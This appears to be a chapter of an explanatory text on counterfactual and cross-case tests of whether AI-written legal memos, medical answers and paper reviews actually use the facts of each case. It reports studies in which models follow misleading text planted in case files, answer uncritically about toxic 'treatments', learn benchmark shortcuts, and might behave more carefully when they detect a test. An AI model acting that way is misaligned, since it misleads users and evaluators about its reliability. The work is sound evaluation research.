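The most direct way to find out whether a memo depends on the agent's email is to change the email and ask for the memo again. Altered riddles use the same idea, and the mirage score compares a model's accuracy with and without images. Testing a legal memo or a clinical assessment takes more care, because someone has to work out the right answer for the changed facts, and a model may give a different answer even when the facts stay the same.

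### The procedure

For the lease dispute, a law firm could proceed as follows:

1. Choose a material fact, such as the email in which the agent accepts the tenant's date.
2. Change only that fact. In the new file, the agent's email refuses the date.
3. Ask an expert to write down the right answer for each file before seeing any memos. With the original email, the client has a good argument for owing nothing if the agent had authority. With the refusal, she probably owes 15 days' rent.
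4. Give each file to the model several times, in separate conversations.
5. Compare the memos' conclusions with each other and with the expert's answers.

The firm would repeat this with many files and add two other sets. In the *immaterial set*, it changes something that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the tenant's name or the wording of a sentence. In the *removal set*, it removes a fact that is needed for the answer. The right response is then to ask for the fact or answer conditionally.

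A test that removes a fact has to leave a sign that it is missing. If the test only deletes the email from the landlord's agent, the file describes a case in which the agent never replied, and "owes 15 days' rent" is a correct answer. But if the lawyer's question still mentions the agent's reply, the model should point out that it is missing.

*Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) shows how to use repeated runs. The researchers ran each original prompt ten times and kept it only if at least 70% of the runs gave the same answer. They then removed one segment and measured how much rarer that answer became:

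$$\frac{c_{\text{orig}}-c_{\text{removed}}}{c_{\text{orig}}}$$

Here $c$ is the share of runs that give the original answer. If 9 of 10 runs answer "owes nothing" with the email and 3 of 10 do without it, the result is (0.9 − 0.3)/0.9, or 67%. A single run of each version could easily have shown no difference.

### Invariance and change alignment

*Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applies such tests to models that must list which articles of China's criminal code apply to a case. The paper sorts changes by whether they should affect the answer.

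| What changes | Should the answer change? | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| People and procedure | No | The defendant's gender or wealth, the level of the court |
| Wording and minor details | No | A paraphrase, facts in another order |
| Misleading additions | No | An invented authority, an instruction to reach a certain verdict |
| Elements of the offence | Yes | The amount stolen, the severity of the harm |
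| Mental state | Yes | Negligence instead of intent |
| Exceptions and conditions | Yes | Self-defence, surrender to the police |
| The line between similar offences | Yes | Fraud instead of theft |

With $f(x)$ for the model's answer to case $x$ and $x'$ for the edited case, they define two measures:

$$\text{invariance} = \Pr\big[f(x') = f(x)\big] \quad \text{over immaterial changes}$$

$$\text{change alignment} = \Pr\big[f(x') \neq f(x)\big] \quad \text{over material changes}$$

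A model that ignores the facts and always gives the same answer has perfect invariance and no change alignment, so a tester needs to measure both. But the formula for change alignment counts any change, including a change to a wrong answer. A model that picked one of ten charges at random each time would score about 0.9 on change alignment, although only 10% of its answers would be right.

For the material changes, Chen and colleagues built 8,000 pairs of short criminal cases, averaging 135 Chinese characters. GPT-5.2 scored 0.74 for change alignment and 0.69 for *statute correctness*, which requires the new list of articles to be exactly right. Statute correctness is the more useful figure because an unstable model can't score well on it by accident. It suggests that GPT-5.2 reached the right result after about seven in ten material changes.

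The 0.74 is harder to interpret. An appendix to the study defines change alignment differently, as an average score on material changes, so the figure may not be the share of answers that changed. The study's sample pair also adds three facts to a bribery case at once: an intermediary, a benefit and a surrender. A changed answer would not show which of them the model had used.

GPT-5.2's invariance was only 0.06, meaning its list of articles stayed the same in 6% of cases, but this figure comes from a different test. Chen and colleagues took longer cases from two other datasets and appended misleading text, such as invented authorities and orders to reach a particular verdict. These cases involve about five articles each, and presumably a change to any one of them counts as a change to the list. It is unclear how much of the instability came from the misleading text without knowing how often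 the lists would change if the model were rerun on the unaltered cases.

The lists were also rarely correct before the addition. Fewer than 1% were correct both before and after it, although only 56% of the initially correct lists became wrong. The low invariance is a reason to be wary of misleading text in a file, but it does not show how GPT-5.2 responds to a new name or a reworded sentence.

The same study proposes LexGuard, a system in which one copy of a model argues for the prosecution and another for the defence. A logic program then checks whether the facts they extract satisfy each article. LexGuard, built on GPT-5.2, raised statute correctness to 0.77 and invariance to 0.26.

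### Requiring both answers to be right

*DecisionPivot* (Zhuang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem with change alignment by using *pair accuracy*, which counts a pair only if the model answers both versions correctly. The benchmark mostly tests *decision models*, which choose from a fixed list of options and give each a probability. A program generates the cases and works out the correct answers.

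In one pair, the price of a product plus shipping has to be less than 500.84 Swedish kronor. Shipping of 24.03 brings the total to 500.83, so the answer is yes, while shipping of 24.05 brings it to 500.85, so the answer is no. A model called Perplexity Decider gave "yes" a probability of 86% in the first case and 84% in the second. The probability fell, as it should have, but not enough to change the answer to no.

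Across 2,400 yes/no pairs, Perplexity Decider assigned "yes" a higher probability in the version where it was correct in 92.3% of pairs, but answered both versions correctly in only 74.1%. In about 18% of pairs, it gave the same answer to both versions even though its probabilities had shifted the right way. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't prove that a model ignored the fact, since it may have given the fact too little weight.

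General models that reason before answering did better. On a sample of 1,296 cases, GLM-5.3 answered every version correctly in 81.5% of groups at its lowest reasoning setting and in 93.5% at a higher one. The higher setting also allowed longer outputs and used different sampling, so reasoning may not explain the whole gain. The results are still good evidence that current models can account for a single changed fact in a short, structured case.

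### How often answers change anyway

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show in *Compared to What?* why the immaterial set is necessary. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answers to 14.9% of 919 medical exam questions when they swapped the patient's gender, and to 14.1% when they paraphrased one sentence instead. The difference was not statistically significant. Without the paraphrase test, the 14.9% rate would have looked like evidence that the model relies on gender.

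Yang and colleagues then re-examined an earlier study that had reported effects of gender and writing style on treatment decisions. Only 5 of 120 tests found an effect significantly larger than that of a harmless paraphrase. The same method did detect gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies, so it can find real effects. Yang and colleagues recommend that the paraphrase change about as many words as the edit under test, since a longer edit may change a model's output more.

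Some rewriting affects accuracy beyond random variation. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) retold 1,000 medical exam cases in different voices while keeping the clinical facts the same. Twelve open models were less accurate when the voice reflected a patient's social or cultural background than when it was clinical. In one case, 8 of 11 models diagnosed Pick's disease from the clinical version, and 8 of 11 diagnosed Lewy body dementia from the cultural one. Rewriting alone does not explain the difference, because the clinical version was also a retelling. Larger models were more accurate overall, but the researchers did not detect a smaller accuracy gap between the voices.

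A model's total score can stay stable while its individual answers change, so testers have to compare the answers case by case. When Zhuang and colleagues reworded their cases in more natural language, one model changed 20.7% of its answers, but no tested model's pair accuracy changed by more than 2.2 points.

### An example with 100 pairs

Suppose the law firm prepares 100 files. For each, it runs the original twice, then runs one version with an immaterial edit and one with a material edit. It counts how often the conclusion differs from that of the first run.

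| Comparison | Conclusions that changed |
|---|---|
| The same file again | 10 of 100 |
| Immaterial edit | 20 of 100 |
| Material edit | 70 of 100 |

The firm can conclude that material facts affect the model's answers. Material edits changed 50 more conclusions than immaterial edits, and chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large (the 95% interval is roughly 38 to 62).

The evidence that immaterial edits matter is much weaker. These edits changed 10 more conclusions than plain reruns did, but the interval runs from about 0 to 20. The firm would need more files to tell whether the model is sensitive to names and wording or was a little less consistent this time.

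Each of the 30 material pairs in which the model's conclusion did not change contains at least one wrong conclusion, because the expert gave the two versions different answers. So the model got both versions right in at most 70 pairs. The number could be far lower, since some changed conclusions may have gone from right to wrong or from one error to another. If both conclusions matched the expert's answers in 55 pairs, pair accuracy would be 55%, and change alignment would count the other 15 changed pairs as successes even though each contains an error.

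The gap of 50 also doesn't mean that the model used the material fact in exactly half of the files. If it always changed its conclusion when it used the fact and changed it 20% of the time when it didn't, it would have used the fact in 62.5% of the files, because 62.5 + 0.2 × 37.5 = 70, but this figure depends on those assumptions.

### Removing facts the answer needs

A model can do well on changed facts and still fail when facts are missing. In *PROSE*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested both. They built 11,478 pairs of Chinese criminal cases covering 261 charges. Each pair has one version in which the facts establish the charge and another in which one decisive condition is different, for example because the defendant acted in self-defence or was too young to be criminally responsible.

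For the removal test, they rewrote 1,150 of the cases in which the facts establish the charge. The barest version contains only the accusation, so the right answer is that the charge is not established. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The score for the pairs is macro-F1, which averages performance on the two possible verdicts.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Score on pairs | Finds charge established on accusation alone | Finds charge established on full facts |
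|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.6 | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Fine-tuned on the pairs | 98.9 | 100.0% | 99.0% |
| Edited with PROSE | 91.5 | 10.3% | 86.1% |

The original model labeled the charge established almost as often from the accusation alone as from the full facts. After fine-tuning, it was nearly perfect on the pairs, but it labeled the charge established for every bare accusation. Wang and colleagues suspect it had learned shortcuts specific to how they built the pairs. It may have learned to label the charge established unless the input included a fact that points away from guilt.

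Wang and colleagues' own method, PROSE, changes some of the model's weights to correct unsupported guilty verdicts while preserving supported ones. It sharply reduced unsupported verdicts, though the model also rejected more cases with full facts. Shifting every verdict towards "not established" cut the rate of guilty verdicts on bare accusations to 0.2%, but the model then accepted only 69.4% of the fully supported cases. A test set with facts removed therefore needs complete cases for comparison. In a further test, Wang and colleagues included shortened cases that kept enough evidence, so that a model could not pass by rejecting every short description.

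The reverse test supplies a missing fact and checks whether the answer improves. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026) tracked models' diagnoses as the models gathered facts step by step. A wrong diagnosis stayed wrong in 272 of 330 steps that added a new fact, and in all 300 steps that did not. Corrections came only after new facts, which suggests that the models used them. Most new facts led to no correction, though some may not have been enough to settle the diagnosis.

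### Checking the reasoning and advice

A memo's conclusion can change while the rest of it stays generic. If the file includes the agent's refusal, a model might switch to "owes rent" but still advise the client only to review the lease and keep records. In other cases, the conclusion should stay the same while the reasoning changes. If the landlord had accepted the date in person, the client would still have a good argument for owing nothing, but the memo should no longer discuss whether the agent had authority. A test that compared only the conclusions would miss an error in either case.

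The expert should therefore list which parts of the memo ought to change and which ought to stay the same. The firm can turn each item into a yes/no question, such as "Does the memo advise the client to pay 15 days' rent?" *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses this approach for free text. A classifier answers one question about each output, and the researchers compare how often the answer is yes before and after they edit the prompt. Their threshold for a change is 30 percentage points. If 2 of 10 memos advised payment with the original email and 9 of 10 did with the refusal, the difference would be 70 points.

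As with rubric criteria, each question should ask what the memo concludes from a fact, not just whether the memo mentions it.

### When the supplied evidence is absurd or dangerous

In some tests, experts could reasonably disagree about what the model should do. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took 203 questions that compare medical treatments, along with the clinical trials needed to answer them. They replaced the treatment's name throughout with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a toxic substance such as mustard gas. They changed nothing else in the trials.

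Nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, could choose from four answers: the outcome was higher with the treatment, lower, no different, or uncertain. Without the trials, they chose "uncertain" more often for the substituted treatments than for the real ones. With the trials, they mostly gave the answers that the original trials supported, even for toxic substances. The pattern held when models wrote freely and Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted their responses into the four answers.

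Mo and colleagues also examined the models' reasoning. One response questioned the reliability of a trial that used cocaine as part of an HIV treatment. Another explained away a SIM card as perhaps "a type of flat, possibly absorbable" material. A third planned, without comment, to subtract the control group's result from that of the "ladder" group. When models were given the trials, up to 80% of responses about toxic substances showed no sign of recognizing the problem. Even when prompted to be sceptical, every model answered "uncertain" less than 13 percentage points more often, on average, for the substituted treatments than for the real ones.

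This is a fairly good result for grounding, because the question asks what the supplied studies show and the models answered from them even when the treatment was nonsense. The same answers would be dangerous as medical advice, because a patient who asks whether a poison works needs a warning. Mo and colleagues do not say how models should respond to every such case, but they argue that current models are too inclined to accept the text. A response could stay grounded and still warn the patient by describing the trials' results and adding that they can't be right. The expert would have to require both parts before the test began.

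The same conflict arises in law. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) asked 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one European Union law affects another, for instance by repealing it. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, answered 62.6% correctly from memory and 92.5% with the texts of the laws. When the researchers altered the texts to imply a wrong answer, it scored 13.4%, although the prompt allowed it to disregard misleading material. Its answers plainly depended on the documents, which is a fault if a lawyer wants the model to check them rather than apply them.

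### Limits of these tests

Good pairs require a lot of expert work. Eight criminal-law students reviewed 12,564 candidate pairs for *PROSE*, with two students assessing each pair independently. They disagreed on 1,492 pairs (12%), and a law professor decided those. The team discarded 1,086 pairs. These experts only had to judge whether the edit was sound and defeated one charge. Stating how a whole memo should change would take longer. Programs can compute the answers with little effort, as in *DecisionPivot*, but only where the rules are exact.

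Experts disagree about which facts are material, and the answer also depends on the task. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026), which tests how models classify reports of violence, treats replacing "two" with "three" as a neutral edit, but changing a number in a lease file could reverse the correct output. A patient's gender is irrelevant to many diagnoses but decisive for some.

Changing one fact can make a file contradict itself. If the firm changes the tenant's notice from 45 days to 75, it also has to change the date on the notice and any remark by the agent that the notice was short. If it misses either change, a good model might rightly flag the contradiction instead of giving the expert's answer.

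An odd file may also lead a model to detect that it is being tested. It might then use the facts more carefully than usual, and the test would overstate how well it uses them in ordinary work. The firm can reduce this risk by making small, plausible edits to its own recent files and mixing the edited files with unedited ones. Keeping the files private also makes a model less likely to learn the pairs in training, as the fine-tuned Qwen model did.

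## Tests that compare outputs across cases

If a law firm has kept its AI-written memos and their case files, it can check whether each memo fits its own file better than it fits the other files. A generic memo fits all the files about equally well. The firm can run this check even if it can't rerun the model and its experts have no time to edit files and work out new answers.

A *copied-facts memo* complicates these comparisons. It opens with the tenant's name and address, the 60 days, the 45 days and the agent's email, but is otherwise identical to the generic lease memo.

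### The shuffle test

An early test of this kind examined AI feedback on scientific papers. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, had GPT-4 comment on 3,096 papers from *Nature* and related journals and 1,709 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. All the papers already had human reviews. The researchers used GPT-4 again to list the criticisms in each review and to find pairs that made the same point. They then calculated a *hit rate*:

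$$\text{hit rate} = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A|}$$

$A$ is the set of criticisms GPT-4 made of a paper and $B$ is the set made by one human reviewer, so the hit rate is the share of GPT-4's criticisms that the reviewer also made.

To test whether GPT-4's feedback was generic, the researchers shuffled it and compared the comments on one paper with a human review of another. For journal papers, the other paper came from the same journal and broad field, such as biological sciences. For ICLR papers, it came from the same year's conference.

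| Papers | GPT-4 and a reviewer of the same paper | GPT-4 and a reviewer of another paper | Two reviewers of the same paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nature* journals | 30.85% | 0.43% | 28.58% |
| ICLR | 39.23% | 3.91% | 35.25% |

After shuffling, GPT-4's hit rate fell by 99% for the journals and 90% for ICLR. It would have stayed about the same if GPT-4 had made only criticisms that suit any paper. The drop is strong evidence that the criticisms GPT-4 shared with human reviewers were mostly about the particular paper. The remaining tenth of the ICLR overlap may come from stock criticisms, which are more likely to recur within a single field.

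The test has two weaknesses. Two papers from the same journal and broad field can have different subjects, so a criticism that merely names its paper's subject may no longer match after shuffling. The test also cannot assess criticisms that no human reviewer made, because these count as misses both before and after shuffling. For the journals, 42% of GPT-4's comments matched no reviewer's, and some of them may have been generic.

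Liang and colleagues also surveyed 308 researchers who had received GPT-4's comments on their own papers. About 31% rated the comments at least as specific as those of peer reviewers, and another 33% rated them less specific than many reviewers' but more specific than some. One researcher wrote that the reasons were "too vague and not domain specific". Vague feedback is compatible with the shuffle test, since a comment can concern one paper's experiments and still not tell the author what to change.

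GPT-4 is more than three years old, so these figures are weak evidence about current models, but the test design is still useful. For lease memos, a lawyer would list the points that matter in each file, and the firm would count how many of them each memo makes. The generic memo's remark that landlords sometimes waive notice requirements would match the lists for many files, so shuffling the memos among files would barely lower its hit rate. The copied-facts memo could pass if the matching is loose, because its statement that "the agent accepted the date by email" resembles the lawyer's point that "the agent's email may excuse the shortfall".

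An even simpler test is to count the points in each output. *Automatically Evaluating the Paper Reviewing Capability of Large Language Models* (Shin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models from 2024 and early 2025 with human experts on nearly 700 rejected ICLR papers. The experts raised more points on some papers than on others, while each model raised roughly the same number on every paper. The experts also listed about twice as many weaknesses as strengths, as expected for rejected papers, but the models listed about equal numbers of each. This suggests that the models followed a template for the length of their lists, although the points themselves could still be specific to each paper.

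Shin and colleagues also sorted the points by target, such as the method or the experiments, and by aspect, such as validity or novelty. The best model's categories matched the experts' with an F1 score of only 0.37. Each model rarely criticized a paper for lacking novelty, which a reviewer can judge only by comparing the paper with earlier work. But matching categories is a crude test of grounding. Experts often question the validity of the experiments, so a fixed review that always did so would often match theirs.

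### Picking the right file out of ten

In the matching test, a reader (a person or a model) receives a memo and $k$ similar files and has to pick out the one the memo is about. If the memos are generic, the reader will be right about one time in $k$. The test does not require a list of expected points.

The reader's accuracy sets a minimum for the mutual information between memo and file. Let $e$ be the share of wrong picks, and suppose each file is equally likely to be the right one. Before reading the memo, the reader's uncertainty is $\log_2 k$ bits. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how much uncertainty can remain afterwards:

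$$H(X\mid Y) \le h(e) + e\log_2(k-1)$$

$X$ is the right file and $Y$ is the memo. The term $h(e) = -e\log_2 e-(1-e)\log_2(1-e)$ is the uncertainty about whether the pick is right. When it is wrong, which happens a share $e$ of the time, the right file is one of the other $k-1$, which adds at most $\log_2(k-1)$ bits. The information the memos carry about the file is therefore at least

$$I(X;Y) \ge \log_2 k - h(e) - e\log_2(k-1)$$

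With ten files and 60% accuracy, $e$ is 0.4, and the minimum is 3.32 − 0.97 − 0.4 × 3.17, or about 1.08 bits out of a possible 3.32. The minimum rises steeply as accuracy improves:

| Accuracy with ten files | Minimum information |
|---|---|
| 10% (guessing) | 0 bits |
| 30% | 0.22 bits |
| 60% | 1.08 bits |
| 80% | 1.97 bits |
| 90% | 2.54 bits |
| 100% | 3.32 bits |

The true figure can be much higher than the formula's minimum. If every memo narrows ten files to two, it carries $\log_2 5$, or 2.32 bits. A reader who guesses between the two will be right half the time, and for that accuracy the formula gives a minimum of 0.74 bits.

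The result also depends partly on chance. If the reader is right about 60 of 100 memos, the 95% interval for accuracy is about 50% to 70%, which corresponds to a minimum of 0.74 to 1.49 bits.

Low accuracy may also be the reader's fault, so the firm should include some memos by experienced lawyers. If the reader can match only 65% of those, then 60% for the model's memos is close to the best this reader could do.

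The wrong files have to be similar to the right one. If the other nine concern divorces and car accidents, the calculation would give the generic lease memo the full 3.32 bits, because the type of task alone identifies its file, as with the random prompts in the *Poolwise* test.

A harder set would contain ten short-notice disputes with similar leases and shortfalls. In one, the agent accepts the date by email. In others, the agent refuses it, never replies, or accepts it even though the lease requires a signed waiver. A reader could use the grounded memo's reasoning about the email to match it to its file, but could only guess which file the generic memo was written for.

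Using similar files doesn't solve the problem of copied facts, because the agent's email would still show which file a memo with copied facts came from. Removing names and addresses from the memos and files helps a little, but the email has to stay in the files because it is a material fact.

### Counting rare sentences, references and numbers

Some measures need no reader, because a program can calculate them from the text. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Penetration in Scholarly Writing and Peer Review*, scored sentences in reviews by how rare they were. For a sentence $s$, their score, SF-IRF, is

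$$\text{SF-IRF}(s) = \frac{O_s}{n}\log\frac{m}{Q_s}$$

$O_s$ counts how many of the review's $n$ sentences resemble sentence $s$, including $s$ itself. $Q_s$ counts how many of the $m$ other reviews contain a sentence resembling $s$. A small language model rates how similar two sentences are, and a sentence rated at least 0.5 counts in proportion to its rating.

Suppose the firm compares a ten-sentence memo with eight memos on other notice disputes. If all eight contain "review the lease carefully", that sentence scores (1/10) × log(8/8), or zero. If only one has a sentence like the memo's sentence about the agent's authority, the memo's sentence scores (1/10) × log(8/1), or about 0.21 using natural logarithms.

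Zhou and colleagues instead used the score to compare each review with other reviews of the same paper. They found that the sentences in reviews by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3 Opus were less distinctive than those in human reviews. The models' reviews covered only 20 papers, and the comparison measured how much reviewers repeated one another. If three models all found the same real flaw in a paper, all three would score lower. Measuring genericness requires comparing outputs across different cases.

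Even then, copying facts raises the score. The tenant's name and address appear in no other memo, so a sentence containing them is rare. Stating the same fact twice raises $O_s$, which roughly doubles the score. Conversely, a similarity model may treat "the tenant gave 45 days' notice" and "the tenant gave 75 days' notice" as nearly the same sentence because they differ by one number, even though that number decides whether the tenant owes rent.

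Another approach is to count references to parts of the source. Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026), in *PRAIB*, had five models review 1,000 machine-learning papers and counted mentions of specific parts, such as figures, tables, sections and equations. They also measured how many of the weaknesses in human reviews each model found, using papers from 2025. The table adds references per 1,000 words, calculated from the averages.

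| Reviewer | Words per review | References per review | References per 1,000 words | Human-noted weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 532 | 2.26 | 4.2 | n/a |
| GPT-5 | 1,449 | 2.47 | 1.7 | 93% |
| OpenReviewer (trained on reviews) | 678 | 2.77 | 4.1 | 73% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1,120 | 4.96 | 4.4 | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 637 | 0.84 | 1.3 | 70% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 898 | 0.74 | 0.8 | 77% |

GPT-5 made about as many references as human reviewers, but in reviews nearly three times as long. It still found the most weaknesses, partly because it listed almost twice as many as human reviewers did. Gemma made about a quarter as many references as OpenReviewer but found slightly more of the weaknesses. The number of references is therefore a poor guide to whether a review addresses a paper's real problems, although Gemma was also the model used to judge which weaknesses matched.

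Żurawicki and colleagues defend the reference count as an easily interpreted proxy for specificity. It correlated only weakly with a separate model's ratings of specificity, at 0.39 for the AI reviews and 0.30 for the human ones. A more detailed prompt also increased the count by a factor of 1.2 to 5.5, depending on the model.

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ActReview*, add technical terms and numbers to the count:

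$$\text{Spec} = L + 0.5\,T + 0.3\,Q$$

$L$ is the number of references to places in the paper, $T$ the number of different terms in capital letters, such as acronyms, and $Q$ the number of numerical expressions. The formula ranks the lease memos wrongly. "Section 12 of the lease requires 60 days' notice, and the tenant gave 45" has one reference and two other numbers, so it scores 1.6. "The agent's email may excuse the shortfall if the agent had authority to bind the landlord" scores zero. The copied-facts memo could therefore score higher than one that reasons closely about the email.

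Ma and colleagues' own results show that the formula may have little to do with quality. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to identify weaknesses in papers and suggest revisions, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning with a separate rubric for each paper and weakness. During reinforcement learning, the average specificity of the model's criticisms fell from 0.96 to 0.57, while its rubric score rose from 0.59 to 0.65. Ma and colleagues write that specificity improved, but their results table shows that it fell.

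Human ratings suggest that the fall did no harm. On 175 examples from newer papers, two annotators rated the final model's comments slightly more useful than the imitation-trained model's (1.68 versus 1.61 out of 2) and its suggested revisions more adequate (1.70 versus 1.51). The final model may have cited fewer sections and numbers while making better points.

Another of their experiments is better evidence of grounding. They tested the final model on 360 combinations of a paper and a type of weakness that the paper did not have. A model that produces stock criticisms would report the weakness anyway, but this one correctly reported nothing in 78.3% of these cases. It still answered in 95.4% of the cases where the weakness was real. A firm couldn't do this experiment with finished memos alone, because it requires running the model again.

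### Predicting what another expert wrote

Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, measure how much an output helps to predict what someone else wrote about the same case. Let $a$ be the review under test and $b$ a human review of the same paper. Their score, GEM, is

$$\text{GEM}(a,b) = \log p(b\mid a) - \log p(b)$$

A language model computes both probabilities. If it gives $b$ a much higher probability when given $a$, the two reviews have a lot in common. Averaged over many papers, the score estimates the mutual information between the two sets of reviews. If the reviewers worked independently, everything the reviews share comes from the paper, so the true mutual information between the reviews can't exceed the information $a$ contains about the paper.

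Reviews can also share their style or restate the same abstract. To remove shared style, the researchers first have GPT-4o summarize both reviews in uniform language. To remove shared summary, they use a variant called GEM-S, which gives the model a synopsis $s$ of the paper from the start:

$$\text{GEM-S}(a,b) = \log p(b\mid a,s) - \log p(b\mid s)$$

A review then earns nothing for repeating what the synopsis already contains.

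As a form of blind baseline, they replaced a human review of each of 300 ICLR papers with one that Claude 3 Sonnet had written from the abstract alone. When GPT-4o graded the reviews directly, the replacements scored 0.72 standard deviations higher than the human reviews. Under the two information measures, the replacements scored lower than the human reviews, by 0.19 standard deviations with GEM and 0.57 with GEM-S.

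The result depends partly on which model removes the style. With Llama 3.2 in place of GPT-4o, the penalty for the abstract-only reviews shrank to 0.08 under GEM and 0.33 under GEM-S. Adding the same meaningless sentences to every review also raised both scores slightly, which it had not done with GPT-4o.

The closest evidence on repeated facts comes from a test in which Xu and colleagues changed the synopsis. Several large models outscored the average human reviewer when the synopsis contained only the abstract, but human reviewers scored highest when it also included the strengths and weaknesses that the authors had stated in the paper. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models had been collecting the authors' points, which human reviewers tend to leave out. The models date from early 2025 or before.

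For the lease dispute, $b$ would be a second lawyer's memo on the same file. It would also mention the 60 days, the 45 days and the email, so the copied-facts memo would make $b$ easier to predict and get a good GEM score. GEM-S can prevent this if the synopsis includes those facts. Suppose the language model gives the second lawyer's conclusion a probability of 10% based on the synopsis alone. The copied-facts memo adds nothing new, so the probability stays at 10% and the memo scores zero. If the grounded memo raises the probability to 40%, it scores $\log_2 4$, or 2 bits.

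This protection covers only what the synopsis contains. If the synopsis leaves out the email, copying the email earns points again. The method also needs a second memo for every file, preferably written by a person, since a model could score well just by agreeing with another copy of itself. It also rewards agreement with the second lawyer even when that lawyer is wrong.

### Catching facts that are copied but not used

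Some memos restate the facts of a case but give advice that doesn't depend on them. The surest way to detect this is to compare the memos produced for two versions of a case that differ in one fact that should affect the advice, such as whether the agent accepted or refused a proposed date. If the advice ignores the facts, the memo's opening will change between versions but its advice will stay the same.

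For finished memos, the firm can adapt the matching test by removing any restated facts and showing the reader only the conclusion and advice. The copied-facts memo then looks the same as the generic one, and the reader can only guess which file it came from. The reader can still match the grounded memo to a file in which an agent accepted the date, because it advises checking whether the agent had authority.

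Perfect accuracy is no longer possible, because different files can properly lead to the same advice. If ten files share five right conclusions, even a reader with perfect memos would be right only half the time on average. The firm therefore has to compare the model's result with the result for conclusions written by experts.

The firm could also test one material fact at a time. Suppose its records contain 50 short-notice disputes in which the agent accepted the date and 50 in which the agent refused it. A lawyer reads only the advice in each memo and guesses whether the agent accepted. If the lawyer is right about half the time, the test gives little sign that the agent's answer affected the advice. A much higher score would mean that the advice varies with the answer, but another fact may be responsible. For example, tenants whose dates were accepted may also have given longer notice.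 The firm could compare disputes in which the notice was short by similar amounts, but to show that the agent's answer made the difference, it would have to change that answer in the same file and generate a new memo.
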